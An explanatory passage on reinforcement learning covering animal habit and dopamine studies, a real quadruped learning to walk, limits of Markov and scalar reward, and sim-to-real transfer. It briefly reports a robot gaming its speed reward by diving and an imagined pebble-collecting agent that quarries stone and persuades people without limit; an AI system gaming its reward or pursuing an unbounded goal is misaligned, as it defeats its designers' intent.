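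| Average wait | Rewards per lever, approximately | Pressed less for the unwanted food? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 700 | No |
| 90 seconds | 235 | Yes |
| 15 seconds | 235 | Yes |
| 90 seconds | 700 | Yes |

A habit formed only when rewards were both frequent and numerous. Neither 700 rewards at the slow rate nor 235 at the fast rate produced one. The difference between the first two rows is uncertain, however. The slow group clearly pressed less for the unwanted food (p < 0.01) and the fast group did not (p = 0.64), but a direct comparison of the two effects was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

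In a third experiment each rat had both schedules, one on each lever, and both levers gave the same pellets. Rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets pressed both levers much less than rats that had not, and the drop was larger on the fast lever. Yet these rats pressed the fast lever more than the slow one, relative to how often they had pressed each in training. They had all stopped eating the pellets by then, so a remaining taste for them cannot explain this. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent reward strengthens goal-directed control and habit at the same time, though they call this speculative.

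The results support part of the 2005 proposal. Two levers seem to protect goal-directed action, since 700 rewards per lever is well above the number that usually produces a habit with one lever. But a system that only counted rewards would treat 700 slow ones and 700 fast ones alike. The uncertainty account could explain the difference between schedules if presses on the slow schedule, most of which earn nothing, give noisier evidence about what a press is worth. In earlier work with a single lever and moderate training, rats on a fast schedule were sensitive to devaluation and rats on a slower one were not. Hu and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to their use of two levers and the greater number of rewards their rats had received.

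### When the animal still wants the food

In all these experiments, the evidence for a habit is that pressing did not fall, but this would also be true if the animal still wanted the food.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that experimenters have taken people's actions for habits when those people still wanted the reward. Tricomi and colleagues found that people who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had practised for one day pressed less. Three later studies failed to find this effect of practice. Two of them concluded that most participants had already formed a habit on the first day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many participants still wanted the snack because they could eat it later.

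The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that stood for money. After training, a message announced that gold would now reduce the participant's earnings. Of 107 students, 71 clearly cut back on pressing the key for gold, and most of the other 36 cut back by less. Longer practice did not produce more habits. Of the 52 students with three days of training, 40 clearly cut back, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. The students whose pressing changed least also tended to rate gold as less unpleasant after the warning, and some may have misunderstood the warning. The further a student rated diamonds above gold after the warning, the more their pressing shifted away from gold, with a correlation of 0.32. When the researchers reanalysed the two earlier snack studies, they found weaker correlations in the same direction between the change in ratings and the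 change in pressing, 0.20 and about 0.28.

Correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained, so weak devaluation is unlikely to be the only explanation. But they do show that a person can seem to be acting out of habit while deliberately working for something they still like.

The same worry about weak devaluation applies to the mice. Manusky and colleagues checked in eight other mice that filling up on one flavour made them prefer the other, but those mice drank for 90 minutes, compared with 45 in the main experiment. Still, 45 minutes was enough to reduce pressing in the mice with little training, and the long-trained mice drank a similar amount. Weak devaluation could explain the result only if the same drink had somehow reduced the flavour's value less for the long-trained mice. The devaluation is more certain in Hu and colleagues' rats, because they pressed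 less for the unwanted food as soon as it reappeared.

### Dopamine that falls before the food returns

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain brain cells release when a reward is better than expected. Once an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, these cells also respond to the tone. In the standard theory, the dopamine signal is the prediction error. When a tone comes without warning, the error is roughly γ times the tone's stored value, because the animal expected very little a moment earlier. The size of the dopamine response should therefore indicate the stored value.

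If so, a large meal should not change the response at first. The tone got its value from earlier pairings with food, and it should keep that value until the animal hears the tone again and finds the food that follows less welcome.

Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that the dopamine response to a food cue can fall sooner than the simple theory predicts. They taught rats that a five-second tone meant a food pellet, and measured dopamine through a fine electrode in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward. In the middle of a session, the rats had 30 minutes with either nothing to eat, 20 grams of the same pellets or 20 grams of their ordinary chow. The tone then sounded three times without food. On the first of these tones, the response was already lower in rats that had eaten pellets than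 in rats that had eaten nothing (p = 0.018). No tone had yet led to an unwanted pellet, so under the simple theory the tone's stored value could not have changed.

A full model of the task does not fully explain the results either. Robke and colleagues expected the pellets to have more effect than the chow, because pellets would reduce both hunger and the specific appetite for pellets. Averaged over the three tones, the two meals had similar effects, although the drop after chow was less clear on the first tone. The response to an unexpected pellet did not fall even though the rats were full, so fullness probably did not simply reduce the whole dopamine signal. The response to the tone recovered within two new pairings of tone and pellet. Robke and colleagues conclude that dopamine reflects a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, or that these categories do not describe it well.

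### A separate value for each kind of reward

An animal may not need a model to change its values at once. In *Reward Bases* (2024), Millidge, Song and colleagues propose that it keeps several stored values for each situation, one for each kind of reward, and weights them by its current needs. Every kind of reward i has its own prediction error, and the total value is a weighted sum:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

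V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + ...

The weight m for food is high when the animal is hungry and low when it is full. Suppose the corridor also has a drink of water, worth 1, on the step out of A. After three walks the animal has two sets of values, one for food and one for water, and it can combine them to suit its needs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value for food | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Stored value for water | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
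| Total when hungry and thirsty | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Total when thirsty but full | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

After a large meal, the food weight drops to 0 and the total changes immediately, without another walk. The old totals return when the animal is hungry again. The animal still doesn't know that B follows A. It learns each set of values by ordinary model-free learning, and the only addition is that it keeps the sets separate until it has to act.

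Millidge and colleagues apply this to an experiment with salt. Rats learned that one lever signalled a sugar solution and another signalled extremely salty water, which they disliked. An injection then put them into a state like severe salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, and they immediately approached the lever that signalled salt. In the Reward Bases account, the rats had already learned how much salt to expect after that lever, and the injection only changed the weight given to salt. This assumes that the brain tracks salt as a separate reward from the outset. An ordinary stored value for the lever would still have been negative. Storing a separate value for each state of need would not have helped either, because the rats had had no chance to learn what salt was worth when they were short of it.

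It also explains why dopamine can fall on the first trial. Papageorgiou and colleagues had measured dopamine in rats that worked for food and sucrose. When the rats had just eaten their fill of one reward, their dopamine response to the lever for that reward was weaker, even before they had earned any more of it. Millidge and colleagues reproduced this by multiplying each prediction error by the weight for that reward. They fitted the weights to the data, so the close match in size is not strong evidence, but a model with an ordinary stored value could not have produced a first-trial drop under any settings.

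Robke and colleagues' findings only partly fit this version. If there is one weight for food in general, eating chow should reduce the response to the tone about as much as eating pellets does, which is roughly what happened. But either meal should also reduce the response to an unexpected pellet, and that response did not change. In Papageorgiou and colleagues' experiment, an unexpectedly large reward raised dopamine only if the rat still wanted that kind of reward. Robke and colleagues think the timing of the meal may matter, because the response to pellets did fall in an earlier experiment where rats ate before the session began.

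If the brain learns several kinds of value, its dopamine cells should not all carry the same signal. Millidge and colleagues looked for differences in recordings from 19 of these cells in one monkey shown pictures that predicted juice or banana. Seven of the cells responded to the kind of reward as well as its worth. The monkey preferred the largest portions of juice and banana to the other rewards, yet the cells' responses to the two corresponding pictures were uncorrelated. Most cells seemed to carry a mixture of the two signals. Millidge and colleagues treat this as preliminary because it comes from a single animal.

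Some of the older results are harder for Reward Bases to explain. In Tolman and Honzik's maze there was no food for ten days, so the stored value for food would have stayed at 0 and could not have guided the rats on day 12. Hu and colleagues' rats stopped wanting pellets but not sugar solution, or the reverse, so they would have needed a separate value for each rather than one for food. Some changes of need also do not take effect at once. Rats that had learned to press for a sweet drink while highly deprived did not press less when their need declined, unless they had already tasted the drink in the less needy state. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call this incentive learning. If need set the weights directly, the rats should have pressed less straight away. The salt experiment may have come out differently because it measured approach to a signal rather than work for a reward.

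A similar method, the successor representation, stores which situations tend to follow which, so it can also handle a reward in a new place, but it needs more memory. Both methods have a limit that does not appear in the corridor. Their stored values describe what follows from the animal's old behaviour, and a different route may be better when its needs change. In a simulated room where the valuable object kept changing, agents using either method adapted quickly but still needed some more practice after each change.

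### Planning a few steps and storing the rest

Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, do without a contest between two systems. Their simulated agent always uses a model, but only for the next few steps, and fills in everything beyond them with a stored value. When it looks two steps past the current action, the value of an action is

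Q = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V

The three rewards come from the model, and V is the stored value of the situation where the search stops. For an agent near a lever, the three steps are pressing it, going to the food tray and eating. If γ is 0.9 and the small penalties for movement are left out, a food reward of 1 adds 0.81 to the value of pressing.

The agent learns what follows each action fairly quickly, but it needs many sessions to build up V. Suppose V adds nothing to the advantage of pressing at first, and adds 2 after long training. If the food then becomes unpleasant, the agent can plan not to eat it, so the planned part falls from 0.81 to 0. Early in training this removes the whole reason to press. Late in training the advantage only falls from 2.81 to 2, and the agent goes on pressing. (The figure of 2 is only an illustration.)

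Okitsu and Sakai ran the simulation with between 1 and 40 training sessions, ten times for each length. The longer the agent trained, the less devaluation reduced its pressing. The same happened when they switched off all learning after training, so the agent was not just relearning more slowly during the test. They did not need to change any setting that shifts control from one system to another.

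This account would also fit the effect of silencing the striatum in Manusky and colleagues' mice, if that region supplies V. Without V, only the planned part would remain, and pressing would again depend on what the food is worth. So far the evidence for the model comes from simulation. Okitsu and Sakai adjusted the penalties for moving to give realistic rates of pressing, and set the depth of the search so that it just reached the food. That depth affects the balance between planning and stored value, but the model does not explain what would set it in a real animal.

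## A four-legged robot that learns to walk in twenty minutes

The rats and mice could already walk when their experiments began, but the robot in this section had to learn to walk from reward. In the early 2020s, most researchers trained legged robots in simulation because they expected learning on a real robot to take too long. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) instead trained a real four-legged robot, using an actor, a critic and no model of its surroundings. It learned to walk in about twenty minutes on a padded floor, then did the same on a mattress, bark, grass and a hiking trail, starting from scratch each time.

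### The robot and its reward

The robot was an A1, made by Unitree, with three motors in each leg. The actor chose a target angle for each of the twelve joints twenty times a second, and a simple controller turned the motors towards those angles. The actor observed the tilt, rotation and speed of the torso, the angles and speeds of the joints, which feet were touching the ground, and the previous action, but had no camera.

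The reward at each step was

r = r_v − 0.1ω²

Here ω (omega) is the rate at which the robot turns left or right, so the second term discourages spinning. The first term depends on the forward speed v and a target speed v*. Below the target it is

r_v = 1 − (v* − v) / (2v*)

Standing still therefore earns 0.5, half the target speed earns 0.75, and walking backwards at the target speed earns 0. The robot gets the full 1 at any speed from the target to twice the target, and less above that. The pole balancer's reward stayed at 0 until something went wrong, whereas this one changes with every small gain in speed.

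A trial ended when the torso tilted by more than 30 degrees. When the robot was about to leave the training area, someone picked it up and moved it. The robot earned zero reward while no foot touched the ground. Outdoors, it had to estimate its speed from its accelerations and leg movements. The estimate was consistently too low but good enough to learn from.

### Using each step many times

The pole balancer learned from each step as it happened and kept no record of it. Smith and colleagues' robot recorded the situation, action, reward and next situation at every step, and learned repeatedly from random samples of these records, a method called experience replay.

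In the three-cell corridor, replay can take the place of two walks. After one walk, the agent has a record of each of its three steps. If it goes through these records twice in order, it makes the same corrections as it would on two more walks, and the values reach 0.10, 0.45 and 0.875 after only three actual steps. The records contain the same facts as a model of the corridor, but the agent uses them only to correct its values, not to predict what an untried action would lead to.

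Old records come from an older and clumsier policy. They remain useful because the critic estimates the value of actions, written Q, and moves each estimate towards

r + γQ(next situation, next action)

To update the critic, the algorithm takes the reward and the next situation from a stored record and the next action from the current actor. A record from the first minute of flailing can therefore still help the critic estimate how well the current policy would do.

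Replay can hinder learning when the surroundings change. If the reward at the end of the corridor disappears, the old records still show a reward of 1, and they keep pushing C's value up until newer records outnumber them. The A1 avoided this problem because it started learning from scratch on every surface.

Learners of this kind usually update the critic once per step. Smith and colleagues updated it twenty times and then updated the actor once, all within the 50 milliseconds between actions, which requires 400 critic updates a second. Their first program ran 700 a second on a workstation but was too slow on the laptop they needed outdoors. The final version ran 2,400 a second.

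Too many updates on too little data can make the critic worse. Suppose two actions are each worth 0.5 and the critic estimates them at 0.4 and 0.6. The errors cancel on average, but the actor favours the action rated 0.6, so the target for the previous situation is calculated using 0.6 instead of 0.5. The overestimate then spreads backwards, as value does in the corridor. Further updates on the same records build on it before new experience can correct it.

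Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit chance patterns in its data. One technique, dropout, switches off a random part of the network during each update, so that no estimate depends on only a few connections. Another, layer normalisation, rescales the signals inside the network, which helps prevent extreme estimates. In simulation, an agent with twenty updates per step and no regularisation needed roughly 30,000 steps to reach the target speed. Using a large group of critics saved about 5,000 steps. Dropout alone did about as well, and layer normalisation alone did better. Smith and colleagues concluded that the agent needs some suitable form of regularisation, but not any particular one.

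A later experiment on a different four-legged robot supports them. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) ran an ordinary actor-critic method with twenty updates per step, and after 40 minutes and 43 falls the robot moved at about one centimetre per second. Their own method, which normalised the critic in another way and needed only one update per step, reached 85 centimetres per second in the same office in a 25-minute session with 15 falls. The robot was acting for only about eight of those minutes, at 40 actions a second, and resets and other interruptions took up the rest. Each result comes from one run, and the two set-ups also smoothed the robot's movements differently, so regularisation may not account for the whole gap.

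### What the designers built in

Smith and colleagues kept the A1's target joint angles close to a set posture, within about 11 degrees for one joint in each leg and about 23 degrees for the other two. When they removed this limit in simulation, the agent made no progress. A random movement within the limit is a small shuffle that usually leaves the robot standing, whereas one across the full range is likely to topple it.

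The posture also mattered because it was both the starting pose and the centre of the permitted range. After early trials on the real robot, the researchers changed it to a deeper crouch, in which the robot failed less often. They also used simulation to tune how strongly the controller damped the joints. Too little damping made the robot unstable, and too much kept it from reaching the target speed.

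When the robot fell, a policy from an earlier project stood it back up, so the twenty minutes do not include learning to get up.

So the robot in *A Walk in the Park* did discover its gait from reward, but its designers had made a gait much easier to find. Such help is common. According to *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026), efficient training on physical robots typically relies on strong built-in knowledge of control, which keeps the robot stable while it explores.

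A tight limit also rules out some good movements, such as long strides. *Grow Your Limits* (2023) widens the permitted range as training goes on. *GPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots trained in simulation.

### Learning afresh on five surfaces

Smith and colleagues trained the robot four times on the padded floor. Each run began with 1,000 random actions, which took about a minute. At first the robot shuffled and edged backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily, and after ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance. By fifteen minutes it had settled on a more cautious gait that kept it upright. In all four runs, the robot learned to walk within 20,000 actions, which is about 17 minutes of movement and 20 minutes in total.

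The robot had one run on each of the other surfaces, and learning took about as long. On a memory-foam mattress, its feet sank in and caught on the fabric cover, so it had to learn to walk without dragging the cover. Its first random movements on a layer of bark about 30 centimetres deep dug it in. Over the next ten minutes it learned to kick up its front feet and pull itself through, though the reward included no term for kicking. It also learned to walk on a lawn and on a sloping trail with roots and pebbles.

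These results show that one learning procedure works on five surfaces, but not that a gait learned on one surface transfers to another, because the robot never carried a policy from one surface to the next. The policy from the padded floor might have failed completely in the bark, or it might have needed only a few more minutes of practice. The pole balancer usually adapted to a new pole in fewer trials than an untrained agent, which hints at some benefit from earlier training, but Smith and colleagues did not measure this benefit on the A1.

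They had reason to favour relearning, because training a policy in advance requires foreseeing the conditions it will meet, and real terrain is hard to foresee. A robot that learns on the spot avoids this problem, but it needs twenty minutes, room to fall and a person to carry it back. It may also end up slower in some places. With the same method and number of steps, Bohlinger and colleagues' robot reached 85 centimetres per second in the office but only 25 on cobblestones.

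### A learned model on the same robot

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, trained an A1 with a model-based method. Their system compresses the robot's sensor readings into a short code and learns to predict how each action will change the code and what reward will follow. The actor then practises on imagined sequences of 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of movement. A critic estimates the value of everything after that, much as Okitsu and Sakai's simulated animals use a stored value for what lies beyond their short search.

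The robot began on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, could stand after about 25, and was walking after about an hour. At twenty actions a second, an hour is 72,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for the model-free robot. The two robots had different tasks, so we can't conclude that the model slowed learning down.

Wu and colleagues' robot had to learn to get up, while the other A1 had a ready-made policy for that. Counting only the last 35 minutes, Wu and colleagues' robot needed about 42,000 steps to learn to walk. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the model had also been learning during the first 25 minutes.

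The rewards also differed. Wu and colleagues gave up to one point for being upright, up to three for holding the hips, shoulders and knees near a standing pose, and up to ten for moving forward. Each part counted only after the earlier parts had reached 0.7, which led the robot through the task in stages. They report only one training run on this robot, so it is unclear how much luck contributed.

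They made a more direct comparison by giving the same task to SAC, the model-free algorithm that Smith and colleagues had built on. SAC learned to roll over but not to stand or walk. The robot and task were the same, but this was again a single run, and in Smith and colleagues' simulations, how quickly SAC learned depended heavily on the number of updates and the regularisation. A clean test would tune both methods equally well and run each several times with the same starting position, joint limits and reward.

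The model-based robots also had to adapt to changes. After the hour of training, the researchers pushed the A1 with a pole. Within ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get back up after hard ones. A robot arm that used the same method had learned at night to move an object between bins, guided by a camera. Its performance collapsed at sunrise, although the bins, the object and the reward were the same, and it needed about five hours to recover. It had learned both its model and its policy from images taken at night, so neither was suited to sunlight.

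### A reward for diving

In Smith and colleagues' early trials, the A1 learned to dive onto its head. They had rewarded forward speed measured along the robot's own body, so when the robot tipped forward, part of its falling speed counted as forward speed. If its nose pointed straight down, a fall at one metre per second would count as one metre per second of forward movement.

They corrected this by projecting the speed onto the ground, so that downward movement no longer counted. The learning algorithm had worked properly, since it had found a way to raise the measured speed. Over a long trial, steady walking would probably have earned more reward than a dive, because a fall ends the trial, but a robot that cannot yet walk is likely to discover falling first.

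A reward is misspecified if it favours behaviour that the designer does not want. This differs from goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even when the reward is right. Someone can see a dive during training and change the formula, but other flaws are less obvious. Even the A1's final reward gives half the maximum for standing still, and Bohlinger and colleagues used the same speed term when they trained their robot to walk in any direction. With one of their two control designs, the robot ended up standing still. The task was also harder and the speed readings were noisy, so the reward for standing may be only part of the reason.

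### A preference that no reward can express

The dive could be fixed because a better reward existed. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some preferences cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the present situation, the action and the situation that follows.

Imagine a robot that shuttles for ever between two corridors, X and Y, and meets people coming the other way. In each corridor it can keep left or keep right. Its designer is equally happy with a robot that always keeps left and one that always keeps right, but does not want it to change sides between corridors. Let x_L be the reward for keeping left in X, y_R the reward for keeping right in Y, and so on. Starting in X, the four possible policies have these returns:

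| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Always left | (x_L + γy_L) / (1 − γ²) |
| Always right | (x_R + γy_R) / (1 − γ²) |
| Left in X, right in Y | (x_L + γy_R) / (1 − γ²) |
| Right in X, left in Y | (x_R + γy_L) / (1 − γ²) |

Dividing by 1 − γ² accounts for the trip repeating forever. The returns of the two consistent policies have the same sum as those of the two mixed policies, because each sum contains x_L, x_R, γy_L and γy_R exactly once.

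Suppose both consistent policies are optimal, each with a return of M. The returns of the two mixed policies then also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, the best possible return, so both must equal M. The robot that changes sides is therefore also optimal, whatever rewards the designer chose. Because the two pairs always have the same total return, the designer can't even make both consistent policies do better than both mixed ones.

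Abel and colleagues state the result the other way round, with the mixed policies as the desired ones. The argument also holds when an action affects which corridor comes next, as long as both consistent policies visit both corridors. If left and right are equally good in X, and equally good in Y, then every combination of them is equally good.

The designer can either pick a side and reward only that, or give the robot a memory of the side it last used and a reward of 1 whenever it uses that side again. The memory makes the last side used part of the situation. With the second option, both consistent policies earn 1 on every later step, and a robot that changes sides in every corridor earns nothing.

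Abel and colleagues also found such cases when they generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. They give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

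Another of their results is that a preference may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for an agent that moves to new places, because a reward that is faultless in one building could favour the wrong behaviour in the next.

### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the much broader proposal that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. They argue that the squirrel needs no separate goal for memory or perception, because in a complex world those abilities help to maximise almost any reward.

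The A1 is a very small example of this. Its reward covered only speed and turning, yet the robot also learned to balance and to kick its feet free of the bark. But its designers had greatly narrowed its choices, and walking is very different from language or social life.

Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim about abilities from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising total reward. The corridor proof applies to the reward hypothesis but does little to weaken the claim about abilities, since many different rewards could lead to good memory even if none of them expressed a particular designer's wishes.

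*Reward is enough* treats reward as a single number, which can combine several aims by giving each a weight. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that agents should receive a separate number for each aim, because no choice of weights will select certain compromises. Suppose a fast gait scores 10 for speed and 0 for saving battery, a frugal gait scores 0 and 10, and a moderate gait scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the moderate gait always gets 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more. The moderate gait therefore never earns the highest weighted reward, even if the owner needs some speed and some battery life. This example depends on the robot having to commit to one gait. If it could split its time equally between the fast and frugal gaits, it would average 5 for each aim, which is better than the moderate gait on both.

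Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards let an agent adapt immediately when its priorities change, as in the Reward Bases account of hungry and thirsty rats. They point out that animals have many drives and that no single signal in the brain seems to combine them.

Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might learn to quarry stone, develop technology and persuade people to help. Vamplew and colleagues think this would be dangerous, because the reward includes no limit on when the agent should stop or what it should leave alone. They accept that separate rewards would not guarantee safety, but think people could specify them more easily and more easily see which trade-off had led to a bad decision.

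Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a single number is enough to express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
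- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a discount that depends only on that step.

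Under these conditions the worth u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the familiar return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The first four conditions are standard in the theory of rational choice, and they would be enough if the reward could depend on the whole history. The fifth condition allows the reward to depend only on the latest step.

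The corridor preference breaks the fifth condition. The designer prefers the agent to keep to the same side in Y as it did in X, so changing the step in X reverses the preference in Y. Multiplying by a discount that is never negative cannot reverse a preference. Adding memory solves the problem because the latest step then includes the previous side.

Several rewards together can express more than one can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some set of rewards can always distinguish the acceptable policies from the rest, as long as the acceptable policies involve no randomness. In the corridors, one number could record how often the robot keeps left and another how often it keeps right, and the designer could accept only policies for which one of the numbers is zero. Bowling and colleagues note that the preferences that only multiple rewards can express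 must break at least one of the five conditions.

The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a sensible goal can break the conditions, and a safety limit can. Suppose a fast gait has a speed score of 3 and causes two falls an hour, a slow gait scores 1 and causes none, and the owner wants as much speed as possible with no more than one fall an hour on average. The owner prefers the slow gait to the fast one. But tossing a coin between the two each hour gives an average score of 2 with one fall, which is within the limit and better than always going slowly. This breaks the independence condition. A penalty p for each fall cannot reproduce the owner's preference. The fast gait would be worth 3 − 2p, the slow one 1, and the coin toss 2 − p, which is halfway between them. All three tie when p is 1, but no penalty makes the coin toss the single best choice.

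## Legged robots moved from simulation to real ground

The A1 robot in *A Walk in the Park* practised on the surface it had to cross. Most legged robots now learn in a simulator instead, where thousands of copies can fall without breaking anything, and the policy runs on the real robot with no further learning. No simulator gets the physics of feet and motors exactly right, so the policy has to work under conditions it has never practised in. Letting the robot learn a little more on real ground to make up the difference can destroy a policy that was already working.

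### Thousands of copies and one policy

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this approach fast enough to run on a single workstation. Earlier policies for rough ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train. Theirs took under 20 minutes, and it controlled ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kilograms. Training went like this:

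1. A graphics processor simulates 4,096 copies of the robot. Each copy starts on its own patch of ground, which may be flat, sloping, rough, stepped or scattered with blocks.
2. The program varies the conditions. Each copy gets a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25 and a random push every ten seconds, which changes its speed by up to one metre per second. The program also adds noise to the sensor readings, based on measurements from the real robot. Other researchers vary the robot's mass and the behaviour of its motors as well.
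3. All the copies follow the same policy for 24 steps, or about half a second. Together they produce 98,304 steps of experience.
4. A policy-gradient method called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updates the policy. It limits how far the policy can move in one update, then discards the experience and collects more.
5. A copy that walks off the edge of its patch moves to a harder one. A copy that covers less than half the distance its target speed requires goes back to an easier one. Stairs rise from 5 to 20 centimetres in height, and slopes from 0 to 25 degrees.
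6. After 1,500 updates, training stops. The researchers load the policy onto the real robot and leave it unchanged.

The total is about 147 million steps, which would take a single robot 34 days of continuous walking at 50 steps a second. The A1 learned from only 20,000 steps, but its task was easier and it reused its old data many times. PPO's inefficient use of data matters much less in a simulator, where data is quick to collect.

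The simulation restarts each copy after at most 20 seconds. If training treated this time limit like a fall, with no reward to follow, the critic would underestimate the value of good walking. Rudin and colleagues therefore added the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed, which raised the total reward by 10 to 20 per cent.

The reward has nine terms. The main ones reward matching a commanded speed and direction, and others penalise collisions, jerky movement and wasted effort. The policy always learned to trot, but often with oddities such as a dragging leg, so the researchers had to adjust the terms' weights to get a gait fit for the real robot.

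In simulation, the policy succeeded nearly every time on stairs up to 20 centimetres high. The real robot also climbed and descended stairs, but its map of the ground, built from laser scans, was less accurate than the simulator's. The researchers limited the robot to 0.6 metres per second because most of the problems occurred at higher speeds.

### What variation in training can and cannot do

Varying the simulator's physics or appearance during training is called domain randomisation. The policy then learns to maximise its average return over all the training conditions:

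average return = sum over conditions c of p(c) × G(policy, c)

Here p(c) is the share of training in condition c, and G is the return the policy earns there. A policy that falls whenever friction is low loses return, so training pushes it towards a gait that keeps it upright on slippery ground. If a condition never occurs in training, its share is zero, and the policy's behaviour there doesn't affect the sum. Two policies could earn the same average return in training even if only one of them could walk on ice.

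A simple example shows both effects, as well as the cost. Suppose a robot has to choose one strength of push and use it everywhere. The push is a fraction of the robot's weight, and the foot grips as long as this fraction is no greater than the friction coefficient. A push that grips earns a reward equal to its strength, because pushing harder makes the robot faster. A slip earns −1. If every friction value in the training range is equally common, the best choices are:

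| Friction in training | Best push | Reward at friction 1 | Reward at friction 0.5 | Reward at friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the middle range, the robot no longer slips at a friction of 0.5, but it is only half as fast on good ground and still slips every time at 0.25. The widest range prevents this but halves the robot's speed again. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in real controllers, which learn an average solution that does not suit any particular robot or place especially well. A robot that could work out the friction from its recent steps would not have to compromise so much, but it would need some memory. The blind agents in the next section use memory to find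 their way.

Rudin and colleagues trained their policy on slopes of up to 25 degrees, and the simulated robots could not climb steeper ones. This failure seems to reflect the limited training range, though physics may explain part of it. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the lowest value in training, a foot slips on any slope steeper than about 27 degrees, whatever the robot has learned.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, provide a clearer test with a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kilograms. They trained one policy on a narrow range of conditions (loads of up to 3 kilograms and friction from 0.4 to 1.2) and another on a wide range (loads of up to 20 kilograms and friction from 0.05 to 1.5). Both policies then ran in a different simulator, either with a 15-kilogram load or on ground with a friction of 0.25. A third policy trained on the wide range and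 also estimated the current conditions from its recent movements. The table gives the share of ten-second commands that each policy completed.

| Training | 15-kilogram load | Friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3% | 54% |
| Wide range | 0% | 0% |
| Wide range, with an estimate of the conditions | 70% | 95% |

The narrow policy still completed about half the commands on slippery ground, though almost none with the heavy load, so leaving the training range does not always lead to failure. The wide policy scored zeros because it had learned to shuffle along on its knees. This kept the robot stable across the whole range, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure because they wanted the robot to walk upright. A policy may therefore handle even conditions within its training range in a way nobody wants.

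Randomising friction also does not separate the rewarded goal from a cue that always accompanies it. The maze agents discussed later show this problem clearly.

### Measuring the robot instead of guessing

Another way to handle the gap is to narrow it. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hang a robot in the air and record about 20 seconds of its joints swinging at different speeds. They then run 4,096 simulations of the same movements with different settings and search for the settings that best reproduce the recording. A robot with twelve joints has 49 settings, four for each joint (inertia, damping, friction and position error) and one delay for the whole robot. The search takes 10 to 24 hours.

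The policy then trains in this corrected simulator, where the motor and body properties stay fixed. Ground friction, terrain and pushes still vary, because measuring the robot can't show where it will walk.

Bjelonic and colleagues compared policies on a real ANYmal commanded to walk forward at one metre per second. A policy trained without a motor model lost control within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. The policy from the corrected simulator walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second. An older method, which uses a neural network to imitate the motors, did about as well but needed more data.

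Precise measurement may also avoid some of the drawbacks of randomisation. The robot walked with straighter knees and used 32 per cent less energy to carry each kilogram one metre than an earlier ANYmal. The earlier robot was a different version trained with a different reward, so better measurement is probably not the only cause.

A simulator based on measurements of the real robot can still leave out something important. ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second in simulation but only about 3 in reality, because its battery could not supply enough current, a limit the simulator did not include.

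The recording must also contain clear evidence of the property being estimated. Dai and colleagues tried to estimate their robot's load and ground friction by matching a simulator to its recorded movements. This worked for a heavy load, and a policy trained with the estimates completed 96 per cent of its commands. On slippery ground, they estimated friction at 0.89 when it was actually 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every command.

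### When further practice makes a policy worse

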